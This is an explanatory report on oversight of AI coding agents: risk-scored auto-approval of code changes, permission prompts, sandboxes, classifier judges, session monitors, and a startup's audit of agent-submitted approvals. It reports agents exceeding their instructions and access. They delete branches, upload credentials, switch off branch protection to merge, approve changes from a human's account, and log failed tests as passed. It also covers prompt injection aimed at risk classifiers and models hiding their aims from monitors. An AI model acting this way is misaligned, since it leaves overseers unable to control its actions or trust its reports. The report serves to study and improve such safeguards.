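Adams and colleagues give the example of a score that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that would cause incidents. If 10 out of 1,000 changes would cause incidents, the score flags 100 changes, including 6 of those 10. The other 4 are among the 900 it does not flag.

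So 6% of flagged changes are harmful, compared with about 0.4% of unflagged ones. If a reader would spot half of the harmful changes, reading the 100 flagged changes would catch 3 of them, and reading the other 900 would catch 2 more. Reading only the flagged changes would therefore catch three fifths as many harmful changes as reading everything, for a tenth of the work, assuming all changes take equally long to read.

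Most changes the score flags are harmless, and it misses 4 of the 10 harmful ones. RADAR therefore also has exclusions and an AI reviewer, and a team that merges unread code still needs a quick way to revert it.

The 60% in this example is better than the results published in 2024. Abreu and colleagues tested several models on 181,052 changes from 2023, of which 305 had caused serious incidents. Flagging the riskiest 10% caught 28% of the incidents with the model then in use and 42% with the best language model. The best model's published percentages imply roughly these figures:

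| Changes ranked by risk score | Number of changes | Number that caused incidents | Incidents per 10,000 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 5% | 9,050 | 80 | 88 |
| Next 5% | 9,050 | 49 | 54 |
| Next 40% | 72,400 | 141 | 19 |
| Safest 50% | 90,500 | 35 | 4 |

The score clearly sorts changes by risk, but the half of changes with the lowest scores still caused more than a tenth of the incidents. Each time a team raises its limit, it accepts changes that are riskier on average than those it already accepted. In this data, the changes just beyond the lowest-scoring half caused incidents at about five times the rate of those within it.

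A company can't simply copy another's threshold, because the number of harmful changes left unflagged also depends on how common they are. At Meta, about 0.17% of changes caused serious incidents. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) reports a rate of about 5% for Amazon's Prime Video. The companies may define incidents differently, so the rates aren't strictly comparable. If the same score flagged 10% of 1,000 changes and caught 60% of the harmful ones, the 900 unflagged changes would include about 20 harmful ones at Prime Video's rate and fewer than one at Meta's.

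### When reading is worth its cost

A person should read a change when

*p* × *d* × *H* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the change still has a harmful fault after all the automatic checks, *d* is the chance that the reader would find it, *H* is the harm that finding it would prevent, and *c* is the cost of reading.

For the deleted gift-receipt function, suppose *p* is 1 in 5,000, *d* is one half and *H* is $10,000. Reading the change is then worth $1 on average. If reading it takes an engineer ten minutes at $90 an hour, it costs $15, so the change isn't worth reading.

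Suppose an agent rewrites the refund calculation. With *p* at 1 in 50, *d* still at one half and *H* at $40,000, reading the change is worth $400, so someone should read it even if that takes an hour and costs $90. At that cost, reading is not worthwhile only if the chance of a fault is below about 1 in 220.

A risk score estimates something close to *p* but not *H*. A change to the shop's sign-in code might have a 1 in 2,000 chance of a fault, but if that fault could cost $2 million, reading the change is worth $500. A system that used only the score might let it through unread. Exclusions by area roughly correct for this by sending changes to people whenever *H* could be very large. The Claude Code team's rule that a person must always approve billing code has the same effect.

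The value of *d* matters just as much. Experiments on code review suggest that people miss many serious faults, and the faults left after tests and an AI review are probably harder to find than average. If a reader has almost no chance of finding a fault, reading won't help, even when the change is dangerous. The team would do better to test the change more, release it gradually or give it to someone who knows the code.

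The decision to have a person read a change should account for the delay and for what that person would otherwise be reviewing. When thousands of changes are waiting, an hour spent on safe ones may take time away from a risky one.

The rule also needs some adjustment for agents that make many similar changes. If a runbook is about to make 2,000 of them, a mistake in the first may recur in many of the others. Catching it early prevents far more harm than that one change could do, so people should read a new runbook's early output closely even if each change looks safe. Meta's track-record requirement and daily limits fit this reasoning.

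The formula leaves out what people learn about the code by reading changes. A team could add the value of that learning to the left-hand side, but it would be hard to measure. Adams and colleagues think losing it is acceptable for now because the changes RADAR handles differ from the ones people usually review. They think the balance may shift as RADAR covers more changes.

### What RADAR's results can show

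RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720, and has handled up to 25,000 a day. The changes it merged had one third the revert rate of other changes and one fiftieth the rate of production incidents, which suggests that RADAR picks safe changes.

They do not show that AI review is better than human review, because the two groups of changes differed from the start. Suppose that under human review, safe changes cause 1 incident per 10,000 and other changes cause 100. If switching to AI review doubled the rate for safe changes to 2 per 10,000, it would still be one fiftieth of the rate for the rest. RADAR's headline result would look the same, even though AI review had made things worse.

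Abreu and colleagues' test shows how strong this selection effect can be. The safer half of changes caused about one eighth as many incidents as the riskier half, when human review was standard for both. RADAR is even more selective, because it also excludes sensitive code, accepts mostly harmless types of change and stops using runbooks that have caused incidents. This extra selection may explain most of the remaining gap.

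The rates also cover every change that RADAR reviewed, including about 204,000 that it did not merge. Some of those may never have been merged, and an unmerged change cannot cause an incident. If all the reverts and incidents came from changes that RADAR merged, the rates for those changes would be about 1.6 times as high. The revert rate would then be roughly one half of the rate for other changes, and the incident rate roughly one thirty-first.

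Experts at Meta examined all the incidents caused by RADAR's changes and judged that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. There were probably few to examine, since one fiftieth of the 0.17% rate from the 2024 study would mean about 18 incidents. The experts also worked for the company that built RADAR and knew that each change had failed. A blind test that mixed these changes with harmless ones would be more convincing.

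Meta also raised RADAR's risk limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues report that the approval rate then reached 60.31% and that safety did not get worse. But they don't give the earlier approval rate, and the safety figures cover the whole period, so nobody outside Meta can tell how many more changes the new limit let through or whether those changes caused more trouble.

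The paper also says that RADAR reduced the median time from publishing a change to closing it by "over 330%", but a duration cannot fall by more than 100%. The figure may mean that the median was 330% longer for changes people reviewed. If that median were 43 hours, for example, RADAR's would be 10 hours, a fall of about 77%. If the figure instead means that the median was 3.3 times as long with human review, the fall is about 70%. The median time spent waiting for and undergoing review fell by 35%. Both differences may be partly due to RADAR handling simpler changes.

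TechSpot reports that major technical and security incidents across Meta rose by 40% in a year. Code changes to internal platforms and infrastructure rose by 220%, but new or upgraded features by only 36%. An internal post from April, quoted in The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*, blamed unchecked agents for "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute". Neither report links these problems to RADAR. RADAR's changes could be safe while riskier changes, or agents acting directly on live systems, cause more incidents. A low incident rate within RADAR is therefore no evidence that Meta's use of agents is safe overall.

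### A closer comparison at Vercel

A fairer comparison would look only at changes of similar risk. Vercel, a web hosting company that also sells AI tools, did this for a large repository containing its public website and customer dashboard. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes a Gemini model that labels each pull request as high or low risk. Changes to payments, sign-in, security or stored data are high risk and need a person's approval. Low-risk changes can merge without it, though engineers may still ask for a review.

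Vercel reverted none of the 671 low-risk pull requests that skipped review and two (0.39%) of the 513 that people reviewed anyway. This comparison is much better evidence than RADAR's because both groups had the same risk label. It suggests that skipping review did no great harm, though the small difference could be due to chance.

The engineers also chose which changes to have reviewed, and may have picked those they were least sure about. If so, the reviewed group was riskier, and similar revert rates could mean that review prevented some faults. Assigning low-risk changes to the two groups at random would settle this, but it would take many changes because reverts were so rare.

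Vercel set its classifier to err towards labelling changes as high risk, because an unnecessary review does less harm than letting risky code through unread. An attacker could also hide an instruction in a pull request to make the model label it low risk, so Vercel strips out invisible characters and never automatically approves changes from untrusted authors. Any team that lets a model decide what people read has to consider this kind of attack.

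### Intercom's approvals

Intercom, which makes customer service software, says in *AI is approving our pull requests* that agents do most of the work on over 93% of the pull requests in its two main codebases, and that an AI reviewer approves about 19% of all pull requests without a human reviewer.

The reviewer consists of several agents with separate jobs. One checks whether the description explains the problem clearly, another checks whether the code matches the description, and others look for logic errors, safety problems and known bad patterns. They also trace how a change affects other parts of the code. In a test on old pull requests, the reviewer objected to a one-line wording change that looked harmless but contradicted a validation rule elsewhere in the code. Few human reviewers would have remembered that rule.

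The reviewer does not approve large pull requests, so engineers have to split them. Small changes are easier to check and to undo. But if a large change is split into ten parts, all ten could be merged without a person looking at the whole change.

Any engineer can ask for a human review. Whoever ships a change remains accountable for it and is expected to watch it go live and be ready to undo it. Intercom depends on this more than a company that releases slowly, because its merged code reaches customers in 12 minutes on average.

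Intercom began with a pilot of just over 100 pull requests and reverted none of them. Even if the true revert rate were 2%, a pilot of 100 would have no reverts about 13% of the time. In the first four weeks of the wider rollout, 497 pull requests written by Claude and approved by the AI reviewer went through.

Intercom reverted 0.53% of AI-written changes to its backend (the part that runs on its servers), compared with 5.39% of human-written ones. For the user interface, the rates were 0.22% and 2.00%. Intercom presents these rates as evidence that its automated approval is at least as good as human review.

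But these figures compare who wrote the code, not who reviewed it. If agents wrote 93% of pull requests and the AI reviewer alone approved 19%, people must have helped approve at least about four fifths of the agents' changes. So if the figures cover the same period, the low revert rate mostly describes AI-written code that people reviewed. The few changes people still write by hand may also be unusually difficult or urgent.

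Intercom adds that people had reviewed and approved every product change that had caused an outage. Like Sashiko's results on kernel bugs, this shows that human review misses some faults, but not how many it catches.

A broader measure, downtime from faulty code changes, fell by 35% while the number of deployments doubled. Intercom changed many things over those nine months, so automated approval may not explain the improvement, but it evidently did not cause a collapse in reliability.

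### PyTorch keeps one reader

RADAR excludes open-source code, but developers of PyTorch, an open-source library for building AI models, have made their own version, called GreenLight. PyTorch (2026) set out the plan in May. The system would approve changes only from maintainers who already had the right to approve changes to the same files, because it depends on trusting the author. It was meant to save time on changes that were already easy to review, without lowering the standard for merging. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that GreenLight was approving maintainers' pull requests by November.

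Under PyTorch's May guidelines, authors should also read every line that an agent writes in their place. If maintainers follow this, they still read the code their agents write, and GreenLight replaces only the second reader. On RADAR's path for bots, it may be that no person reads the code.

### More attention for the riskiest changes

The case for letting safe changes through unread depends partly on people using the time they save to read risky ones well. Meta tested a way to improve those reviews in a randomised trial, which is stronger evidence than anything published about RADAR. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, describes the trial, which covered the 5% of changes with the highest risk scores over five weeks, 15,794 in all. Half went through the usual review. The other half got an extra reviewer, and their authors saw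 a warning if they tried to merge without dealing with the risk. They could override the warning by giving a reason.

The extra reviewer led to 6% more comments, and authors abandoned 13% more of their changes. The number of changes whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold rose by nearly 10%. The extra reviewer added less than 0.5% to the time from publishing a change to merging it.

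The trial did not report whether incidents fell. A lower risk score is only a proxy, and authors had a reason to aim for one because a score below the threshold let them skip the extra approval. Some may have made their code safer, while others may have made it look more like code the model scores as low-risk. Reviewers spent only about 1% more time actively looking at the changes, which is surprisingly little for an extra reader.

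Some engineers complained that Meta often picked the wrong reviewer, so Paraspatki and colleagues built a new recommendation system that gives more weight to people who have recently worked on the same files and with the same author. In a second trial, the reviewers it recommended made about 10% more comments than those chosen by the old system. The final risk scores showed no clear change.

Reviewers at Vercel seem to have used the time they saved to review high-risk changes. After low-risk changes stopped needing approval, each reviewer had just over 5 pull requests a week instead of 13. The wait for a first review of large, high-risk changes fell from 24.7 hours to 9, and the share of high-risk reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. This is a before-and-after comparison, so security concerns may have risen because the changes became riskier.

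The share of high-risk changes that reviewers approved with hardly any scrutiny stayed at about 12%. Vercel rolled back one change during the experiment because it caused an incident. The classifier had correctly labelled it high risk, and a person had reviewed and approved it.

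## Permission and monitoring while the agent works

Code review, whether by a person or a model, covers only the code an agent submits. While it works, an agent also runs commands, and some take effect immediately. Suppose the online shop's agent is testing the new cancel button and runs a script to delete old test orders, but the script connects to the live database. The script deletes customers' orders before the agent opens a pull request, which may not include or mention the script.

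Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents in which an agent took the initiative in a way its user had not intended. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes cases in which an agent deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared repository after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster, or tried to change a live database.

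Companies can guard against this in four ways, and many combine them. A person can approve each command, a sandbox can limit what commands can access, a second model can allow or block commands, and monitors can examine sessions afterwards and alert a person.

### A person approves each command

Claude Code originally asked its user for permission before almost every command or file change, though it could read files and run a few harmless commands without asking. By March 2026, users were accepting 93% of these requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% in August.

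Anthropic takes this as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. The acceptance rate alone is weak evidence of that, because a perfect reviewer would accept 98% of requests if 98% were safe.

In an experiment described in the August article, an outside firm had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with the agent. Partway through each session, the firm replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

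Fatigue could explain that decline, but it can't explain most of the failures, because even fresh testers approved about five in six dangerous commands. Some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. Others may not have understood the commands. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval requests in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, which gives users very little information for deciding whether to approve it.

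*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those 105, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request was too uninformative to judge. People may review better when they can understand what the agent proposes. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, though many of those rejections may be about preference rather than danger.

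Developers who carefully review agents' code don't seem to check agents' actions more closely than other developers do. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agents' code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. Among the other developers it was 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without a close look (70%) than those who knew of none (43%). This gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more.

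Constant requests also lead people to approve actions in advance. In Claude Code, 62% of users had switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), who interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since people may approve only because they are tired of being asked.

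Rules that users write beforehand don't necessarily help. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) had 113 participants supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. Some participants approved every action themselves, some had a model screen the actions first, and some set four standing rules. According to Salerno and colleagues, the standing rules blocked less overreach than either alternative, and people explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions when asked. The screening model had referred all seven to a person, but flagging a dangerous action gives little protection if the person then approves it.

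### A sandbox limits what commands can reach

A sandbox is a closed-off part of a computer in which programs can reach only certain files and network addresses. Commands that stay within those limits run without review by a person or model. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox in which Claude can change files only in the working folder and connect only to approved servers. The operating system enforces these limits on Claude's commands and on any program those commands start. If Claude needs something outside them, Claude Code asks the user.

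For the shop, a sandbox could contain a copy of the order database and no connection to the live one. The faulty clean-up script would then fail or delete only copies, even if everyone had overlooked the mistake. The main advantage of a fixed limit over asking a person or a model is that it works the same way on the thousandth command as on the first. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic now argues for such limits instead of relying on permission requests or the model's own safeguards alone, and that it had to revise some of its designs after failures.

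A sandbox restricts what an agent can access, whether or not its actions match what the user wanted, so it would let an agent delete a week of unsaved work in the permitted folder. Maintaining a sandbox also means configuring it for each new tool. And much useful work needs outside access. For example, an agent can't release software from a sandbox that can't connect to the servers.

### A second model decides

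Anthropic's auto mode and OpenAI's auto-review both use a second model to make permission decisions in place of the user. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced Anthropic's system in March, and interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor now start in auto mode by default. OpenAI released auto-review for Codex in April. The two systems differ mainly in what the second model evaluates and what information it receives.

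| | Auto mode (Claude Code) | Auto-review (Codex) |
|---|---|---|
| Passes freely | Reading files, most edits in the project folder, and actions that the user's narrow rules allow | Anything the sandbox permits, such as edits and local commands in the allowed folders |
| Goes to the second model | Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests | Requests to go beyond the sandbox, such as network access or edits elsewhere |
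| The second model sees | The user's messages, the project's instruction file and the agent's commands | The user's messages, the agent's visible messages, its relevant commands and their results |
| The second model does not see | The agent's own messages or the results of its commands | The agent's hidden reasoning |
| After a refusal | The agent gets a reason and looks for a safer way | The agent gets a reason and must find a safer way or ask the user |
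| After repeated refusals | At 3 in a row or 20 in a session, the user decides again | At 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews, the agent's turn ends |

Anthropic withholds the agent's messages from the classifier so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. It also withholds command results because a web page or file may contain hostile instructions. In Anthropic's tests, adding this material made the classifier worse at catching agents that overstepped. Without it, however, the classifier can't check some facts. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job 123, the classifier can't verify whether the agent looked that number up or made it up.

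The auto-review model can see where the number came from. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the model can also look things up without changing anything, though it rarely does. But a reviewer that reads more has more that could mislead it, and *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that tests found cases where the model wrongly approved a command. Nobody has published a test of the two designs with the same agent and the same reviewing model, so it is unclear which is better.

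Both systems also have to determine what the user has agreed to. In auto mode, telling Claude that it "can force-push" (overwrite shared history) doesn't lift the block unless the user names the branch. A user can also forbid an action in conversation, such as deploying before a review, and the classifier will block it. But Anthropic warns in its documentation that this protection can be lost if Claude Code shortens a long conversation and drops the message. A written rule that denies the action doesn't have this weakness.

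OpenAI gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. After those refusals, the agent found a safer way in 4 cases and stopped to ask a person in 3. Under the old arrangement, a person would have had to answer all 720 requests. A person can consider three requests carefully, but the new arrangement depends heavily on a well-chosen sandbox, because 93% of the actions never went to the reviewer.

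Claude Code can also run without a user to ask, for instance in an automated job. Anthropic's March article said the program would end such a run after repeated refusals, but the current documentation says Claude skips the refused action and keeps working. A team that wants a person to know about the refusal therefore has to arrange that separately.

### Missed and wrongly stopped actions

A judging model can let a dangerous action through or stop a safe one. To compare the published rates, suppose the model checks 1,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. The real proportion is unknown and surely varies between teams.

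| Judge and test | Dangerous actions missed | Safe actions stopped | Expected among the 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, real actions by employees' agents | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 | 1.7 missed, 4 wrongly stopped |
| The same test, quick first stage only | 6.6% of 52 | 8.5% of 10,000 | 0.7 missed, 84 wrongly stopped |
| Auto mode, generated attempts to send data out | 5.7% of 1,000 | Not tested | 0.6 missed |
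| Auto mode, August experiment | 11% of 1,053 | Not reported | 1.1 missed |
| Paid testers, August experiment | 86.4% of 1,053 | Not reported | 8.6 missed |
| Auto-review, generated cases of overstepping | 9.7%, sample size not given | 0.9%, sample size not given | 1 missed, 9 wrongly stopped |

The first two rows show a tradeoff that Anthropic chose. The classifier's first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. A second stage reasons about what the first flags. In the example, the second stage prevents about 80 needless refusals but lets through about one more dangerous action. Needless refusals usually require only a retry, so a team whose agents can touch customer data might prefer to accept more of them.

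The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly counted the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, one user had asked Claude to "clean up the PR" but had not mentioned overwriting history. Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step back for anyone who carefully checks every command.

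OpenAI's 0.9% is the share of requests that the reviewer refused although users had approved them. Some of those refusals may have been right, since people approve requests so readily. The reviewer caught 99.3% of generated cases in which hostile text was meant to make the agent run outside code or send data out. It caught 90.2% when the test also included deletions and data tampering, though Trębacz and colleagues say most of the additional misses weren't serious.

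If only 1 of the 1,000 actions were dangerous, auto mode would have about a one-in-six chance of missing it and would still wrongly block about 4 safe ones. Most refusals would then be mistaken, and users who notice this may start overriding the classifier by habit, which would bring back the original problem.

Only the August experiment gave people and the classifier the same commands, and the classifier did far better. The results also show that a tired or hurried person would add little as a second check. Testers caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed (5%), compared with 137 of the 937 that it blocked (15%). Commands that get past the classifier thus seem to be harder for people to catch too, much as two AI reviewers tend to miss the same faults in code.

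Anthropic also graded real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose the mode themselves, and some may have used manual approval because the work was risky.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test agents against hostile instructions. None of the 720 attempts against Anthropic's newest models succeeded in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded with the permission checks off, so the models themselves provided nearly all the protection. For Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, auto-review cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI updated auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these figures.

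### Monitors examine the session

A monitor reads the record of what an agent did, usually without delaying the agent. In a risk report, Anthropic lists automatic after-the-fact monitoring of its staff's Claude Code use as a safeguard separate from monitoring pull requests.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes two ways of monitoring tests of its models. The first uses a classifier to detect when a model aggressively probes its test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This is stricter than auto mode, which lets the agent try again and may not alert anyone. The second uses automated monitors to review transcripts of recent tests. These monitors found setup errors in some test environments, which a check on single actions could easily miss.

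OpenAI tracks how often auto-review refuses actions and how often users override it, and it looks for agents that try to game the reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues say auto-review does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its aims, since such a model could make an innocent-looking request or do harm inside the sandbox. They recommend additional monitoring to address this risk, including monitoring the model's reasoning.

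A monitor can prevent more harm the sooner someone acts on what it finds. If the shop's agent wrongly refunds two orders a minute, acting on an alert after half an hour limits the damage to 60 refunds, while a report after ten hours comes too late to prevent 1,200. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed several unintended actions by Claude on real websites in October, including a false tip to police that took two months to detect and report.

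False alarms from a monitor also take up more of people's time. When auto mode wrongly refuses an action, the agent tries something else, but when a monitor wrongly raises an alert, a person has to investigate. At a company whose agents take a million actions a day, a false alarm rate of 0.4% would mean 4,000 false alerts daily. Monitors therefore need to rank alerts by severity, and people will read only the most severe. Most developers have no such system. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, only 20% said they logged or audited what their agents did.

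### What code review would miss, and the reverse

Anthropic describes three actions by Claude that auto mode stopped inside the company. After an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site. In a long session, it tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 running units and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. When asked to set up read-only access to billing, it tried to use a role with full administrative control. A later review of the agent's code might have found nothing wrong, and the report would already have been public.

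Permission checks miss most faults in the code itself. For example, the agent would introduce the security hole in the shop's cancellation code through an ordinary edit in the project folder, and both systems allow such edits without evaluating them. A code reviewer might notice the hole before the shop releases the code.

The two kinds of check overlap in places. When the agent saves or uploads changes, auto mode examines some of them, such as a CI file that would send a password somewhere new. By default, it also stops Claude from approving its own pull request, switching off CI checks, or merging a pull request that no human has approved.

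People watching an agent work intervene more often to correct its mistakes than to prevent harm. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, 54% because its approach was wrong or too complicated, 51% because it had changed more than they asked, and 34% because of a risky command. dig.watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt more often. Interrupting seems a better use of their attention than approving each step, because a classifier that looks for harm won't stop an agent from spending an hour on the wrong feature.

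Letting agents run without interruption also gives code reviewers more to do. Anthropic says auto mode users at its business customers produce about 25% more pull requests. This difference may exist because busier developers adopted auto mode sooner, but any increase that auto mode does cause adds to the changes waiting for review.

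## A fintech startup's approvals: what the record of a human decision shows

A rule requiring a person's approval before agents merge code works only if the team can tell a person's approval from an agent's. At Bashi AI, a London startup whose software helps credit funds assess borrowers, GitHub's records were not enough to tell them apart. Adam Manji, the technical lead, describes the problem in *Who Approved This?*, an October 2026 study of all 786 pull requests that the company merged in the product's first twelve weeks.

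Bashi AI's product reads confidential financial documents, and prospective clients wanted to know how the company protects those documents. The company was therefore preparing for a SOC 2 audit, which required it to explain how every change reached the product.

### SOC 2 and separation of duties

In a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report, an independent auditor gives an opinion on how a company secures its systems and its customers' data. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) publishes the criteria, and each company writes its own rules, called controls, for meeting them. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were well designed on a certain date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, so the auditor typically picks a sample of changes and asks for evidence about each one.

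The criterion for software changes, CC8.1, expects a company to authorise, test and approve them. It does not require a second person to review the code, but a company can make that one of its controls. METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) is a public example. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, requires someone other than the person who made a change to approve it.

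This is separation of duties, the principle that nobody should be able to complete a sensitive process alone. A company might forbid the employee who enters a supplier's invoice from also paying it. In the online shop, an engineer would find it harder to send refunds to their own bank card, because a colleague would have to approve the code. The colleague might also notice honest mistakes.

GitHub's *Demonstrating end-to-end traceability with pull requests* (2023) recommends building an audit around pull requests, since discussion, testing and approval all happen there. But an approval from a colleague's account is good evidence of separation of duties only if that colleague gave it.

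### Three engineers and many agents

Bashi AI's engineering team is Manji and two software engineers, who both write and review code. All three use agents. Manji ran many Claude Code sessions at once and gave them different jobs. One tracked the work and merged finished changes, another reviewed the engineers' pull requests and relayed approvals, and others built features. No agent had its own GitHub account. Manji's sessions used Manji's account, which also had permission to change the rules that protected the shared code.

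Suppose that at the online shop, an engineer's agent writes the cancel button and opens a pull request from the engineer's account. One of the lead's agents reviews the code, confirms that the tests passed and approves the change from the lead's account. Another agent merges it from the same account. On GitHub, it looks as if one person wrote the change and a second approved and merged it, although perhaps neither has read the code.

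Manji compared GitHub's records with saved session transcripts, which go back to 14 September, to find out what agents had done. Of the 786 pull requests, 229 carried a marker naming an agent. Manji attributed another 428 to agents because they came from the lead's account. The transcripts support this, since they show that agent sessions opened 330 of the 342 such pull requests in the period they cover. In total, agents had a part in about 84% of the merged pull requests.

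### The property tested

The company's rule applied to the main branch, which holds the shared code, and the production branch, which holds the version that customers use. A change could enter either one only after someone other than its author had approved it and the required tests had passed. Manji turned this into a property with two conditions, which a program can check for every merge:

- **Approval:** before the merge, an account other than the author's approved the exact version that was later merged. This must be that account's latest review, and nobody may have dismissed it.
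- **Tests:** the latest run of the required tests to start on that exact version before the merge also finished before the merge, and passed.

Suppose a colleague approves the cancel button at 10:00, an agent adds a line of code at 10:05 and a script merges the changed code at 10:10. The merge fails the first condition because the colleague approved a version without the new line. If the tests start at 10:09 and pass at 10:15, the merge also fails the second condition because nobody knew the test results at 10:10.

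GitHub can enforce both conditions through a feature called branch protection. Manji still checked them against the records to find merges that happened while protection was off, went into a branch it did not cover, or relied on a tool that had misread the test result. Checking all 786 pull requests takes about a thousand read-only requests to GitHub, so a team could easily do it every night.

### Results by period

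The rule became stricter in steps. The table leaves out 63 merges by a bot that updates third-party components.

| Period in 2026 | Merges | Valid approval | Tests passed first | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setup, 21 July to 27 September | 391 | 105 | 379 | 103 (26%) |
| Transition, 28 September to 2 October | 59 | 41 | 55 | 41 (69%) |
| Final, 3 to 16 October, all branches | 273 | 267 | 267 | 267 (98%) |
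| Final, main branch only | 263 | 263 | 263 | 263 (100%) |

During setup, administrators could merge without approval and usually did. These merges rarely had problems with tests, but in 264 cases no other account had approved the change before the merge, and in 22 more the approval was for an earlier version.

The rule applied during the transition period, but agents suspended it for individual merges, mostly during urgent security work. Of the 18 merges that failed the test, 14 received approval afterwards and 4 never did.

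The stricter rule may have slowed the team down. The median time from opening a pull request to merging it rose from 1.0 hours during setup to 21.7 hours afterwards, though the team also changed its tests and how it merged code in those weeks. Requiring approval of the exact version also meant that people had to approve some changes twice. After setup, GitHub dismissed 106 approvals because the pull request had changed, and in 29 of those cases the change only brought the branch up to date with the shared code. Approving unchanged work again adds little, and one engineer said it took "close to zero effort".

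### Seventy-one approvals from the lead's account

Of the 263 merges into the main branch in the final period, 192 had a valid approval from an engineer's account. The other 71 (27%) had one only from the lead's account. According to the transcripts, agent sessions submitted every approval that the lead's account gave to a colleague's pull request after the setup period. In 57 of the 71, the code also carried a marker showing that an engineer's agent had worked on it. GitHub's record of those 57 merges looked like the work of two people, although one agent had helped write the change and another had submitted the approval.

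For some of the 71 approvals, Manji had made the decision and a session passed it on, while for others Manji left the decision to a session with instructions to look for faults. Nobody recorded which were which, so the study does not establish who decided each one, and Manji does not conclude that 71 human decisions were missing.

An auditor would be unlikely to notice. In a random sample of 25 of the 263 merges, about 7 would probably be among the 71. Each of those 7 would have an approval from the right account, for the right version, with passing tests, and Manji expects an auditor to take these for the technical lead's own approvals. By 16 October, 43 of the 71 changes had reached production, which put them in the set an auditor would sample from.

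Some of the other 192 may not reflect careful human review either. Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' computers, and one engineer uses agents to draft reviews.

The same uncertainty affects merges. After setup, agents or their scripts carried out or scheduled at least 310 of the 317 merges from the lead's account. A study of public GitHub records would have counted all of these as merges by a person. The company can still hold the lead accountable for everything done from that account, but it cannot tell from the record whether the lead considered a particular change.

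### Where the gate did not hold

The agents' credentials let them change the approval rule itself. In the transition period, agents' scripts repeatedly suspended enforcement, merged a pull request and restored enforcement moments later. Most of this happened under an emergency procedure that the team had recorded, and auditors treat a late approval under such a procedure differently from no approval at all. But agents made every change to the protection settings that Manji found in the transcripts. Separation of duties is weak if the account that gives the approval can also turn off the approval requirement.

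On 1 October, while enforcement was off, a merge script read a summary of the test results instead of the result of the required test. It merged four pull requests and logged them as passed, although three had failed the test and the test had not yet started on the fourth. The test was also failing on the main branch that day for a date-related reason, so the four changes may have been sound. The log was still wrong, and a company that gives such a log to an auditor as evidence would be passing on the error.

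Protection also covered only the main and production branches. On 14 October, an agent merged seven linked pull requests into working branches in 58 seconds. For six of them, the approval was for an earlier version and the tests had not started. This broke no rule, and the combined change of 1,325 lines got a new approval and passed its tests before it entered the main branch. GitHub attributes all seven merges to the technical lead, although an agent planned and carried them out.

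Agents did not reliably follow written instructions. In August, an agent told to do research and take no action merged two pull requests. Manji learned of this from a routine query, not from the agent's report. The team responded to mistakes by writing standing corrections for agents to read in later sessions. Of the 45 corrections it wrote between 21 September and 8 October, 3 had an enforcement mechanism, 7 had a partial one, and 35 were only text.

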